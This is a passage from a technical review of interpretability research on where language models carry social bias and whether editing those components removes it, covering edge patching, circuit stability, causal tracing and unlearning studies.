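estimated effect = (corrupted value − clean value) × slope of L at the clean value

5. Average the size of this effect over many pairs of prompts, rank the edges, and keep the top k. Researchers call the result a circuit.
6. Patch the top edges for real and measure what happens to L.

Suppose an edge carries the value 3 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one, and the slope at the clean value is 0.05. The estimated effect is (1 − 3) × 0.05 = −0.10, a fall of ten percentage points in the probability of a positive word. This estimate assumes the slope stays constant between 3 and 1. If the curve flattens along the way, the real fall might be only five points.

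Syed and colleagues found errors of this kind in a small model that completes documentation for computer programs. The estimates were about twice the true effects and only weakly related to them (R² = 0.27, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship). Even so, on two of three tasks, the ranking was better than a slower automated search at recovering circuits that researchers had worked out by hand. The scores are therefore useful for shortlisting edges, but only the last step shows what those edges do.

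### Afghans, doctors and liberals

Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, applied the method to GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama-2. For nationality bias, they put 224 nationalities into "… people are so" and "As expected, … people are so". For gender bias, they put 320 occupations in place of "doctor" in "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded" and "The doctor did a miracle, and everyone praised". The corrupted prompts used "Emirati", for which they had seen no bias, and "broadcaster", the occupation with the most gender-neutral predictions. Their main score was the total probability of positive words (or male words, for gender) among the ten most likely next words.

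*Localized, unstable, and entangled* (Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) studied "us versus them" bias in the same three models and Llama-3 8B. It compared 660 prompts such as "Consider yourself liberals. We are so", covering 165 identities, with versions that say "they". The score is the probability of positive words minus that of negative words, using a list of words that people had rated for happiness. In 30-token continuations, all four models also wrote more positively after the "we" prompts, and the difference was largest in Llama-2.

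Neither score compares groups directly. A model that was equally warm about every nationality would do "badly" on the first one. The corrupted prompts partly correct for this, because an edge scores highly only if it carries something different for Afghans and Emiratis. In the "us versus them" study, however, Prama and colleagues mainly used a corrupted prompt that replaces "liberals" with "abc" and keeps "we". It therefore finds edges that respond to the named identity, which may not be the ones that distinguish "we" from "they".

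### How many edges does it take?

Both groups call the bias localised, but they use the word very loosely if the percentages that Chandna and colleagues report are shares of all the edges in the model. They had to ablate up to 40% of the top-ranked edges in GPT-2 Small and Llama-2, and 60% in GPT-2 Large, before the score fell by 90%. As a share of all edges, 40% is about 13,000 in GPT-2 Small and over 600,000 in Llama-2. Removing that many edges could also lower the score simply by damaging the model.

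They also found that the important edges cluster in certain layers. In GPT-2 Small these are layers 2 to 6. In Llama-2 they are layers 0 to 11 and 30 to 31, which is 14 of its 32 layers.

Prama and colleagues used much smaller sets. They kept the top 30 edges, ablated the rest, and measured the gap between the new score and the full model's. In a separate test, they patched the top 1% of edges and compared the result with that of patching the same number of random edges. The first three columns of numbers are for the "we" prompts.

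| Model | Full model's score | Gap with only the top 30 edges | Gap as a share of the score | Fall in bias, top 1% patched | Fall in bias, random 1% patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.277 | 0.168 | 61% | 3.24% | 1.62% |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.250 | 0.214 | 86% | 14.76% | 5.69% |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.175 | 0.142 | 81% | 26.41% | 6.27% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.233 | 0.150 | 64% | 35.60% | 9.88% |

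The table doesn't establish that the 30 edges carry even a fifth of the bias, which would be impressive for less than 0.1% of the edges in any of the models. A model with every edge ablated may still favour positive words after "We are so", and without its score we can't tell how much of the remaining score comes from the 30 edges. Llama-2's gap is also among the largest as a share of its full score. It looks like the best case in Prama and colleagues' comparison because they compare the gaps in absolute terms, and both its gap and its full score are the smallest.

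Their most striking evidence for localisation is a graph in which removing the top 5% of edges cuts the total of the scores estimated by edge attribution patching by at least 90% in several of the models. Removing the edges with the highest estimates is bound to reduce that total quickly. When they patched the top 5% and measured the bias itself, it fell by 5.66% in GPT-2 Small and 35.48% in Llama-3.

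Patching more edges in the Llama models made almost no difference. In Llama-3, the bias fell by 35.60% with 1% of the edges patched and by 35.43% with 10%. This may be because the corrupted prompt still contains "We are so". Once the edges that carry the identity have been replaced, the model may respond to "abc" as it would to any group called "we", and most of its positive tone may have come from "we" even before patching.

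Patching the top 1% of edges reduced the bias two to four times as much as patching random edges, which is the best evidence that the ranking found edges that contribute to the bias. Bias is somewhat concentrated in those edges, but patching them leaves roughly two thirds or more of it in place.

### Do different prompts use different edges?

Chandna and colleagues found almost no overlap between the top edges for nationality bias and those for gender bias. A second method, based on sparse autoencoder features, gave a similar result. They conclude that each kind of bias has its own circuit.

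The prompts don't allow such a clear conclusion, because the nationality and gender prompts differ in much more than the kind of bias. The model has to supply an adjective after "so" in the first and a pronoun after "scolded" in the second. The results of rewording suggest that the top edges depend on the form of the sentence at least as much as on the bias. Adding "As expected," to a nationality prompt hardly changes its meaning, yet the two versions had few top edges in common. The two gender prompts, one about a mistake and the other about a miracle, have opposite meanings but nearly the same grammar, and they shared many edges.

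Neuron searches that keep the prompt's form constant support this reading. Gamboa and colleagues used the same fill-in-the-blank instruction for seven kinds of bias and found some overlap between all of them. Neurons for gender, nationality and social class tended to overlap most with those for other biases, which the team takes as a sign that these three are central to how models represent bias. Some of the shared neurons may instead help with filling in a blank with the name of a group.

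In *Fairness Pruning*, Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026) looked for neurons whose activation changes when, say, "Black" is replaced with "Asian" in a prompt. They tested three small models and five kinds of bias. In the two Llama models, the top 1% of neurons for one kind of bias shared about 34% to 49% of their members with the top 1% for another (a Jaccard index of 0.20 to 0.32). The gender neurons overlapped least with the others. English and Spanish neurons for the same kind of bias shared only about 23% to 33%, so an edit to the English neurons can't be expected to work in Spanish.

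Long lists with little overlap can still share their strongest components. In GPT-2 Large, the edge from the last feedforward layer to the output ranked first for both nationality and gender, in every version of the prompts. In GPT-2 Small, the two positive nationality lists shared few edges overall but two of their top three. These stable edges aren't necessarily good places to edit. The last feedforward layer's output probably matters for almost any prediction, so its edge would rank highly whatever behaviour the researchers studied.

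Prama and colleagues compared the top 300 edges for positive continuations after "we" with the top 300 for negative continuations after "they". The overlap was 76% in GPT-2 Small, 69% in GPT-2 Large, 51% in Llama-2 and 33% in Llama-3. Random lists would share less than 1%. The researchers suggest that the larger models use more specialised edges.

The random lists don't rule out a less interesting explanation for the downward trend. A list of 300 edges is 0.9% of the edges in GPT-2 Small but less than 0.06% of those in the Llama models. In a much larger pool, many more edges may have nearly the same score as the 300th, and small differences between prompts can then change much of the list. Comparing the same percentage of edges in each model would help settle this. The four models also differ in design and training data, as Prama and colleagues note, so the trend may have nothing to do with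 size.

### Do the edges survive further training?

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on new text. If fine-tuning moves a bias to other components, developers would have to search for the responsible components again after every update.

Jeoung and Diesner (2022) found early signs of such movement in *What Changed?*, which repeated Vig and colleagues' analysis on several versions of GPT-2. One version was trained further on text with swapped genders ("his work" for "her work"), a common way to reduce gender bias, and another was trained to detect toxic comments. The attention heads with the strongest effect on gender bias were in layer 0 of the original model, layers 1 and 5 of the debiased one, and layer 10 of the toxicity detector. In a model with both kinds of training, they were in layer 0 again.

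This evidence is thin because it covers only the top three heads on two sentences, one about a driver and one about a housekeeper. The result for the original GPT-2 also differs from that of Vig and colleagues, whose search began with heads in layers 4 and 5. Since two analyses of the same model disagree this much, some of the movement between versions may come from the analysis. The strongest effects of single numbers in the residual stream stayed in the first two layers across versions. As with Vig and colleagues' result, this may only show where the occupation word enters the model.

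Chandna and colleagues fine-tuned three models on Shakespeare, which has nothing to do with nationality bias, and separately on text that says positive things about every country. Both kinds of training noticeably changed the top edges in every model. The Shakespeare result is more troubling for editing because, by their account, that training leaves the bias unchanged, so the same bias would come from a different set of edges.

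Prama and colleagues also trained models on Shakespeare, and found that the effect depended heavily on the model. GPT-2 Small kept 92% of its top "we" edges and 88% of its "they" edges. Llama-3 kept about half of each. GPT-2 Large kept 10% of its "they" edges, and Llama-2 kept 2% of its "we" edges. The GPT-2 Small result contradicts Chandna and colleagues, who saw clear changes in that model after training on the same kind of text. The two studies used different prompts and scores, and may have trained for different lengths of time.

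The results were even stranger when Prama and colleagues targeted the bias itself by fine-tuning the models to respond to "we" and "they" more evenly. GPT-2 Small kept 98% of its top edges, which is possible because training can weaken the signal an edge carries without changing its rank. Llama-3 kept none of its top "we" edges, yet it kept 84% of its top edges when the researchers scored the "we" and "they" prompts together. The two Llama-3 results are hard to reconcile if the lists are reliable, since the "we" prompts are half of the combined data.

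### How much of the instability is noise?

Before concluding that a bias has moved, we need to know how much the list of edges changes when the model stays the same. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured this in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2 1B, using three standard tasks unrelated to bias, such as matching a verb to a singular or plural noun.

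Part of the variation between prompts is real, because the effect of a typical edge in GPT-2 Small still varied by about half its average size when each edge was patched individually, without the straight-line estimate. Edge attribution patching, which relies on that estimate, added error, and the variation was then often larger than the average effect.

They then drew 100 random samples of prompts from the same dataset and ran the whole search on each. The resulting circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.561. Two lists of equal length with that index share 72% of their edges. Two searches for the same behaviour might therefore agree no better than the "we" and "they" edges in GPT-2 Small, which overlap by 76%. The comparison is rough, because the tasks were different and many of the circuits contained fewer than 35 edges. Still, Prama and colleagues' low figures, such as 2% and 10%,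 are much harder to explain by sampling alone.

The search settings can matter even more than the prompts. On one task, changing how the search averaged the scores and replaced the activations gave a circuit with an index of only 0.086 relative to the typical one. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index over at least 100 such samples is above 0.8, or about 89% of edges shared. Neither edge study of bias reports this test.

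Better methods can reduce some of this noise. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, scored each edge by following how its value changes as the input moves from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. The resulting circuits were at least as consistent between samples as those from an improved version of edge attribution patching, and often more consistent.

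The circuits still differed between wordings. On verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, the sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model really does use different circuits for different wordings of one task, and that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find because the task can be phrased in endless ways. In one of their examples, a circuit that promoted plural verbs in one sentence promoted singular verbs when they patched it in another.

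Méloux and colleagues found rewording less disruptive. Their paraphrased prompts gave an average index of 0.799, higher than new samples of the original prompts did. But they didn't paraphrase the sentences for verb agreement, the task where Wu and colleagues show the two separate groups. How far a circuit carries over seems to depend on the task and on how much the sentence changes.

A bias edit based on "Afghan people are so" could fail in the same way as the toothache edit and have little effect on a story about an Afghan family.

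### What else do the edges do?

Chandna and colleagues also checked whether patching the biased edges harms other abilities. They patched the top 400 edges in GPT-2 Small, 1,000 in GPT-2 Large and 3,000 in Llama-2, or about 1.2%, 0.1% and 0.2% of the total. They tested the models on judging whether sentences are grammatically acceptable (CoLA) and on finding the names of people, places and organisations (CoNLL-2003). Each cell gives the percentage change in bias, grammar and name-finding, in that order.

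| Prompts used to find the edges | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Large | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Afghan people are so" | −35.9 / −22.6 / −20.4 | +8.9 / −3.1 / −6.0 | −9.2 / −2.1 / −0.01 |
| "As expected, Afghan people are so" | −30.4 / −18.1 / −12.6 | −71.3 / −4.7 / −3.4 | −35.4 / −0.01 / +0.01 |
| "… did a mistake, and everyone scolded" | −21.9 / −0.7 / −2.7 | −2.9 / −6.4 / −0.2 | −28.8 / −5.7 / −6.3 |
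| "… did a miracle, and everyone praised" | −19.9 / −2.6 / −2.8 | −1.2 / −10.0 / −1.2 | −25.0 / −7.1 / −3.9 |

Editing out bias harms some models much more than others. Llama-2 lost almost no performance when its nationality bias was reduced by 35%, while a similar reduction in GPT-2 Small lowered its performance on grammar by more than a fifth. In GPT-2 Large, the gender edits reduced grammar performance more than they reduced bias. Nationality edits did more damage than gender edits in GPT-2 Small, but less in Llama-2. In GPT-2 Large, the nationality edits raised bias by 9% or lowered it by 71%, depending on two words at the start of the prompt.

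The patching method itself could account for some of the losses, which Chandna and colleagues take as evidence that the biased edges also do other work. Patching needs a corrupted version of every test sentence, and they made these by replacing nouns with "XYZ" or swapping two words at random. Swapping two words often makes a good sentence ungrammatical. An edge that carries information from the scrambled sentence will therefore make the model less accurate on grammar, even if the edge has no special connection with bias. To show that the biased edges are unusually important for grammar, the researchers would have to patch the same number of other edges in the same way, and the table doesn't include that comparison.

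Prama and colleagues compared patching biased edges with patching random ones, and the results weaken their conclusion that bias is "entangled" with general ability. Patching the top 1% of biased edges lowered Llama-3's performance on grammar by 20.7%, but patching random edges lowered it by 19.0%. On HellaSwag, which asks for the sensible continuation of an everyday scene, the losses were 54.0% and 50.4%. In both GPT-2 models, patching random edges harmed grammar more than patching biased ones. Patching thousands of edges at once seems to harm a model wherever those edges are.

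The damage also makes the bias results harder to interpret. Perplexity on ordinary text rose by about 440 in GPT-2 Small and by more than 100,000 in Llama-3, and a model in that state can barely predict text. However, the random edits did about as much damage and reduced the bias much less, so general damage can't explain the whole effect.

Some of the perplexity figures for the larger edits are probably wrong, because separate measurements on three models would not normally end in the same digits. With 5% of the edges patched, the reported increases for GPT-2 Large, Llama-2 and Llama-3 are 24,092.63, 35,092.63 and 47,092.63. With 10%, they are 140,336.20, 180,336.20 and 210,336.20.

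Much smaller edits can leave general ability almost unchanged. Martra and colleagues zeroed up to 40 neurons in Llama-3.2 1B, and the model kept an average of 99.49% of its performance on tests of knowledge, reasoning and language. They conclude that bias and general ability depend on separable circuits. The result doesn't establish this, because removing 40 random neurons might be just as harmless. The edit also didn't reliably reduce bias, which rose in some cases and fell in others. Their score measures how strongly a neuron reacts to a change of group but not the direction of the reaction, so the 40 neurons included some that push towards the stereotype and some against it.

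Larger neuron edits that do lower bias have done more harm to models' other abilities. Gamboa and colleagues' models, for example, lost accuracy on knowledge questions. *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs* (2025), a study of bias in conversations, found that permanently zeroing the biased neurons gave the largest immediate drop in bias but made the model's answers shorter, vaguer and off-topic, even when the conversation had nothing to do with social groups.

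Components that contribute to one bias can also suppress another. In one experiment in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025), ablating a set of features lowered gender and race bias by a little under 10% each but raised education-related bias by 75.5%. The edit would have looked successful in a test of only gender and race bias.

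## Does knowing where a behaviour sits tell you where to edit?

Researchers who find a few biased heads usually then change them, and if the bias weakens, they count this as evidence that the bias was located there. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) breaks this argument into four steps and lists Vig and colleagues' study of gender bias among the many that follow it.

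1. Use some rule of thumb, such as a probe, to pick a candidate location.
2. Run the model on a set of inputs and record the activations there.
3. Change those activations and let the model produce new outputs.
4. If the outputs change as expected, conclude that the behaviour is located there.

A successful edit shows that the behaviour can be changed from this location, but it might also be changeable from many others. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) lists three questions that such an edit leaves open: whether edits work better where the signs of localisation are stronger, whether the behaviour can be changed only from this location, and whether this is the best place to edit.

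### Facts in GPT-J

Hase and colleagues tested whether knowing where a model stores a fact helps in choosing where to edit it. Causal tracing, which restores parts of a clean run inside a noised one, had suggested that on average facts sit in early-to-middle feedforward layers, which is why ROME edits a layer in that range by default. But individual facts vary a lot. In GPT-J, a 28-layer model, the traces of many facts peak in layers 1–3 or 16–20. If location matters, an edit at layer 6 should work best on the facts that tracing places at layer 6.

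The team took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, such as the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid, and used ROME to replace the right answer ("Spain") with a wrong one ("Sweden"). They did this at nine different layers. For each fact and layer they compared two numbers:

tracing effect = share of the probability lost through noise that the restored states recover

edit success = (probability of "Sweden" after the edit − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

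If the edit raises "Sweden" from 0.02 to 0.95, its success is 0.93 / 0.98, or about 0.95.

At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse on the facts that tracing placed there. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

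The 94.7% is weaker evidence than it looks. ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, layer 28, so most of the variance probably comes from the gap between that layer and the rest, and there were few failures for tracing to predict. But the conclusion also holds on a harder measure. When Hase and colleagues scored how well the edit carried over to rephrased prompts, the layer explained only 27.9% of the variance, and tracing added just 2.4 points.

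They also considered whether most facts are spread over so many layers that any edit hits part of them. But tracing added only 0.2 points even in the 74 cases where it pointed to only a few layers. Locating facts by zeroing activations instead of restoring them didn't help either, which matters for bias because many bias studies locate components by ablation.

### Four other editing problems

The mismatch might arise because editing writes in a false answer, while tracing looks for where a true one is stored. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four variants of the editing task that more closely resemble tracing, each with four editing methods: ROME, a related method (MEMIT) that spreads the change over several layers, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five. The last column gives the largest increase in explained variance, in percentage points, from adding tracing results to the choice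 of layer with any of the four methods.

| Editing problem | Prompt | Goal of the edit | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the original) | Normal | Raise "Sweden" | 0.2 |
| Tracing Reversal | Normal | Raise the word the model gives when the university's name is noised | 1.5 |
| Fact Erasure | Normal | Lower "Spain" | 0.3 |
| Fact Amplification | Normal | Raise "Spain" | 1.1 |
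| Fact Forcing | Noised name | Raise "Spain" | 3.2 |

A link between causal tracing and edit success reappears in Fact Forcing, where the edit has to make the model say "Spain" even though noise has obscured the subject's name. This is almost the same task as causal tracing, and Hase and colleagues attribute the link to the noised prompt that the two share. Nobody needs such an edit in practice. Even here, the layer alone explained 63.4% of the variance in edit success, and tracing added 3.2 percentage points. In Fact Erasure, the variant closest to removing a bias, tracing was almost useless for predicting edit success.

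Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can work at a layer where the fact doesn't seem to be because information builds up gradually in the residual stream, so a strong enough change at one layer can override what five or ten others have added. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." In the toy model of the nurse prompt, any active neuron could supply the vector that restores the tie, even if it previously had nothing to do with gender.

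They don't test this explanation, and they find it somewhat puzzling because swapping whole layers of a transformer does great damage, so it ought to matter where information enters. They still think causal tracing correctly finds where the model carries information about a fact, but they treat where to intervene as a separate question.

### Truthfulness in 16 heads

Wang and Veitch studied attention heads and truthfulness, a behaviour much broader than recalling a single fact. They started from inference-time intervention, an existing method that makes a model more truthful by changing a few heads. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

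To choose the heads, they trained a small classifier on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones, and kept the 16 heads whose classifiers were most accurate. The intervention adds a fixed vector to each chosen head's output. This vector is the head's average output on true answers minus its average on false ones, scaled by a chosen strength. They scored the model's answers for truthfulness and for informativeness and multiplied the two scores, so that a model can't do well by giving noncommittal answers.

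The 16 chosen heads did far better than 16 random sets of the same size (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), many of which had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. By the standards of most bias studies, this properly controlled result would be excellent evidence for localisation.

But the control was flawed because the same activations determined both which heads to choose and which vector to add. If a head's output barely distinguishes true answers from false ones, the difference between its average outputs for the two is mostly noise. The random heads therefore received poor edits, and their failure might reflect those edits rather than the heads themselves.

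### Finding the best edit at a chosen place

A fair comparison gives every location the best edit it can have. Wang and Veitch found these edits by training them, using a method that developers normally use to align whole models with human preferences. Each training example is a question with a true and a false answer, and the training looks at

margin = ln(probability of the true answer after / before) − ln(probability of the false answer after / before)

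Suppose an edit raises the probability of the true answer from 0.02 to 0.04 and lowers that of the false one from 0.06 to 0.03. The margin is ln 2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 1.39. Training penalises the squared distance between the margin and a fixed target, 1/(2τ). With τ = 0.3 the target is 1.67, so training would increase the margin slightly. The target also keeps the model from drifting further from its original behaviour than the task requires.

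The edit itself has to stay within the chosen heads. In each layer it has the form

change to the residual stream = (a · o) × (W₁b₁ + W₂b₂ + … + W₃₂b₃₂)

where o is the list of outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, and W_h is the fixed matrix that carries head h's output into the residual stream. Training chooses b_h, the vector to add at head h, and a, which sets how strongly to add it on a given prompt. To confine the edit to heads 5 and 12, say, the researchers hold every other b_h at zero and train the rest.

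Training edits on the 16 chosen heads made the model about as truthful and informative as training the output matrices of all the heads. In many cases, training edits on 16 random heads worked as well, including on the sets that had looked useless under the simple intervention. Wang and Veitch then sampled 24 single heads at random and trained an edit for each. Five of these edits matched the results of training all the heads, and none of those five heads had high classifier accuracy.

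If the sample is representative, editing any one of about 200 of the model's 1,024 heads could be enough. Location still matters to some extent, since edits to the other 19 heads in the sample fell short. The single-head edit is also not fully local. It writes through one head, but Wang and Veitch describe restricting only the vectors b to that head, so the edit's strength, a · o, can depend on every head in the layer.

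The chosen heads' only advantage over random heads was a slightly better score on multiple-choice questions, where the researchers compare the probabilities of fixed answers and the model writes nothing. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs also compare the probabilities of fixed texts, so a bias study that relies on them could find that its chosen heads are special even if random heads work just as well for changing what the model writes.

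### What carries over to bias

Neither study tested social or answer bias. Hase and colleagues used short English prompts about simple facts and warn that other kinds of knowledge may behave differently. A stereotype that depends on many weak word associations might be harder or easier to override with an edit in one place than a fact such as the location of a university.

Both studies also tested edits that can write something new into the model, whereas many bias studies only remove a component. An optimised edit at a random head works by adding a function the head never had, which zeroing can't do. So if zeroing three particular heads weakens a stereotype and zeroing random heads doesn't, as Yang and colleagues found in BERT, those three heads were contributing to it. The neurons Liu and colleagues studied in FairBERTa were also contributing to bias, since zeroing them and doubling them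 moved it in opposite directions.

The objection applies again when a study adjusts its edit until the bias score improves. ATLAS tunes its scaling factors on every prompt, and UniBias searches over sets of components to mask. With enough freedom to adjust, many locations may give a good score. The objection also applies when someone uses an ablation result to decide where to rewrite weights, since zeroing didn't predict where ROME would succeed.

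Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of mismatch in *BiasEdit*, which traced a social bias and then edited it. They adapted causal tracing by adding noise to the word for the group (such as "girls") and measuring how much each restored state widened the gap between a stereotyped and an anti-stereotyped sentence. In GPT-2 medium, the gender trace was strongest in the feedforward layers near the bottom of the model, with a peak at layer 5. They then trained small auxiliary networks to produce weight changes for the first three or the last three layers. Edits near the top did less damage to the language score, especially in Mistral-7B and Llama 3, so they edited the last three layers in their final version of GPT-2 medium.

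This evidence is suggestive but limited, because they didn't edit layer 5 itself or any layer in the middle, and they had no random locations for comparison. How they trained the edit also mattered a great deal. Their training penalised changes to the probability of meaningless sentences. Removing gender bias from GPT-2 medium lowered its language score by 8.8 points with this penalty and by 52.4 points without it.

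### Is a well-placed edit harder to undo?

The best reply to this is that changing an answer is too weak a test of an edit. An edit can change the answer to one prompt and leave the underlying knowledge intact, as the toothache edit did. The right location may matter for making an edit general and lasting.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) provides good evidence that the components with the largest effect on an output are not always the best ones to edit. It distinguishes between components that look up a fact and components that turn it into an answer. When a model reads an athlete's name, feedforward layers first add information about the athlete's sport to the residual stream, and later components extract it to produce the answer "basketball". Methods such as causal tracing rank components by their effect on the output, so they tend to favour the extraction components.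 Editing those leaves the information about the sport in the residual stream, where other components can still use it to produce the answer.

To find the lookup layers in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, Guo and colleagues trained probes to predict an athlete's sport from each layer's activations and chose the layers where accuracy rose sharply. They then fine-tuned only those layers to change the sport the model gives for 16 or 64 athletes, while training it to keep its other facts and general fluency. They applied the same training to components chosen by causal tracing, to random components and to the whole model.

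On multiple-choice questions, a format the edits hadn't been trained on, only the lookup edits carried over meaningfully. They beat the other edits by more than 40% in how often the model picked the new sport. The team then retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after lookup edits. The lookup edits also had slightly fewer side effects on similar facts in a second dataset, CounterFact.

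The localised and random sets in these comparisons had equal numbers of parameters, so the size of the edit doesn't explain the advantage. But when the task was to change every athlete in one sport, most locations did about equally well. The relearning test was informative for only one task, because in the others the facts came back too easily or hardly at all, wherever the edit was. Guo and colleagues agree with Hase and colleagues about causal tracing. Editing the locations it identified often worked no better than editing the whole model.

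### Planting knowledge in a known place

All these studies have to guess where the knowledge is. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) avoided guessing by putting the knowledge in a known place themselves. They used two models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, and 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors.

1. Train the whole model on 90% of the questions.
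2. Pick a random 10% of the model's feedforward vectors and train only those on the remaining questions.
3. Make the model forget the questions from step 2, changing either the vectors that learned them or a different random 10%.

Changing the right vectors did not consistently remove more of the planted knowledge than changing the wrong ones for the same damage to the model's other knowledge, although it should have if location matters for editing. Across four unlearning methods and two measures of this trade-off, the differences were small and inconsistent in direction, and every p-value was above 0.3. Lee and colleagues also trained the edited layers to reproduce the outputs of a model that had never seen the planted questions, and the wrong vectors could do this about as well as the right ones.

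This is the strongest evidence against localised editing, because even perfect knowledge of the location didn't help. But Lee and colleagues tested only the balance between forgetting and retention, not whether the knowledge was easier to bring back. They also note that freezing 90% of the vectors during training is artificial, and that the result may not hold for models trained normally.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted the personal details of synthetic people in known weights of two OLMo models, with 1B and 7B parameters, then tested whether different unlearning methods changed those weights. They measured precision as the chance that a weight holding the details ranks above one that doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5. Existing methods scored between 0.50 and 0.52. An "oracle" method, for which the researchers specified the weights to change, scored about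 0.91.

The oracle removed email addresses well, and fewer of them resurfaced after further training than with any other method. For phone and driver's licence numbers, it was no better at preventing resurfacing than SimNPO, the best existing method, which can change any weight. When removing email addresses from the 7B model, SimNPO lost 28.8 points on the MMLU knowledge test, while the oracle lost only 1.5. MemFlex, which chose its locations no better than chance, also lost 1.5 points, so the oracle's small loss does not show that precision limited the damage.

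Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise targeting can make unlearning more robust. Their comparison can't show whether the improvement came from the location or the method, because the oracle also used a different training objective from the other methods. They don't report running the oracle's procedure on the same number of randomly chosen weights. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, that kind of comparison showed no advantage from targeting.

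### The stage may matter more than the component

Guo and colleagues' positive result is compatible with Lee and colleagues' negative one. Lee and colleagues drew both the right and the wrong vectors at random from the whole model, so the two sets sat at similar depths, whereas Guo and colleagues compared different stages of the computation. So it may matter a good deal whether an edit comes before or after the model looks something up, but very little which vectors it changes within that stage.

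For the nurse prompt, this would favour editing where the model links "nurse" with women over editing the late neurons that raise the probability of "she". Integrated gap gradients measures a neuron's effect on the final word probabilities, so it resembles the methods that did poorly in Guo and colleagues' tests. Gamboa and colleagues tested their edits in a different format from the one they used to find the neurons, but they made no matching edit at an earlier stage, so we can't tell whether one would have carried over better to the new format.

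Side effects may also depend on how much the unwanted knowledge is mixed with the rest. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six small models on Wikipedia. For some of the models, they spent part of the training steering what the model learned from biology articles into a few designated heads and neurons. They then made each model forget biology using three standard methods that did not use any information about those components. For the same amount of forgetting, the models that kept biology most separate lost about four times less of their other knowledge under two of the methods. Under the third, they lost 1.3 times less, a difference within the margin of error.

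Wybitul and colleagues attribute this to less entanglement, or less shared structure between biology and everything else. But the training also concentrated biology in a few places, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of entanglement and localisation. Either way, the benefit came from how the models learned, and developers can't change how a finished model learned a stereotype.

### Controls for a study that edits bias

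A bias study that wants to claim its location is the right one to edit would need most of the following.

- Random locations with their own best edits. Drawing random sets is not enough: the researchers should also tune the edit for each set as carefully as for the chosen one. Reusing the chosen set's recipe repeats the flaw in the first truthfulness comparison.
- An unrestricted edit of the whole model with the same training objective, to show whether restricting the edit gains anything.
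- Comparison at equal strength. A gentle edit will always look safer than a strong one, so the study should compare damage at the same reduction in bias, as Wybitul and colleagues did for forgetting, or compare bias at the same level of damage.
- A test on each stereotype separately. If localisation guides editing, the edit should work best on the stereotypes that depend most on the edited components. An average over hundreds of stereotypes can hide the absence of any such link.
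- A different format for testing. Someone who finds components with "The nurse said that" should also test multiple-choice questions, descriptions that avoid the word "nurse", and longer passages that the model writes itself.
- An attempt to bring the bias back, by retraining the edited model on half of the stereotypes and checking whether the other half return. The halves should involve unrelated stereotypes, because a model could reasonably generalise from nurses to midwives.
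- Prompts where the same association is correct, such as "The actress said that", alongside tests of general ability. The random edits should go through these tests too.

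## What happens when gender bias is edited out of the weights?

Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2023), in *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation*, traced gender bias to a group of feedforward layers in Meta's LLaMA models and rewrote those layers. Their method, DAMA, is a good test of weight editing because they measured the models' stereotyped association of "nurse" with "she" separately from their correct association of "actress" with "she".

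### Separating stereotypes from facts

They used a list of professions that people had rated on two scales, each running from −1 (female) to 1 (male). The factual score says how far the meaning of the word settles the person's gender. The stereotype score says how strongly people associate the word with one gender. "Lifeguard" has a factual score of 0 and a stereotype score of 0.6. They put each word into prompts such as "The lifeguard laughed because", measured how far "he" was ahead of "she", and fitted a linear regression:

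P("he") − P("she") = a × stereotype score + f × factual score + c

The coefficient a measures how much the model relies on stereotypes, f how much it relies on the word's meaning, and c its general lean towards "he". In the unmodified LLaMA 7B, a was 0.235, f was 0.320 and c was 0.072. For "lifeguard", the formula predicts a lead for "he" of 0.235 × 0.6 + 0.072 ≈ 0.21, or 21 percentage points. The actual lead on the prompt above was 15 points (26% to 11%). An ideal edit would reduce a and c to zero and leave f unchanged.

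Limisiewicz and colleagues used causal tracing to choose where to edit. They restored one feedforward layer's output at a time and fitted the regression to the resulting probabilities. Gender returned most clearly when they restored a layer from 0 to 5 at the profession or from 18 to 25 at the last token. They chose the later group because it seemed to carry less factual gender, and because they expected an edit there to work for professions they hadn't used. The final edit covers layers 21 to 29 of 32, so it only partly overlaps with that group.

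### A projection in two dimensions

DAMA edits one layer at a time.

1. Run prompts about stereotyped professions and record the layer's output at the last token.
2. For each prompt, use gradient descent to find the outputs that would make the model continue with "he", "she" and "they".
3. Find the directions in the recorded outputs that correlate most strongly with these gendered outputs.
4. Remove those directions from every feedforward vector in the layer.

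For a single direction b of length 1, the last step is

new v = v − (v · b) b

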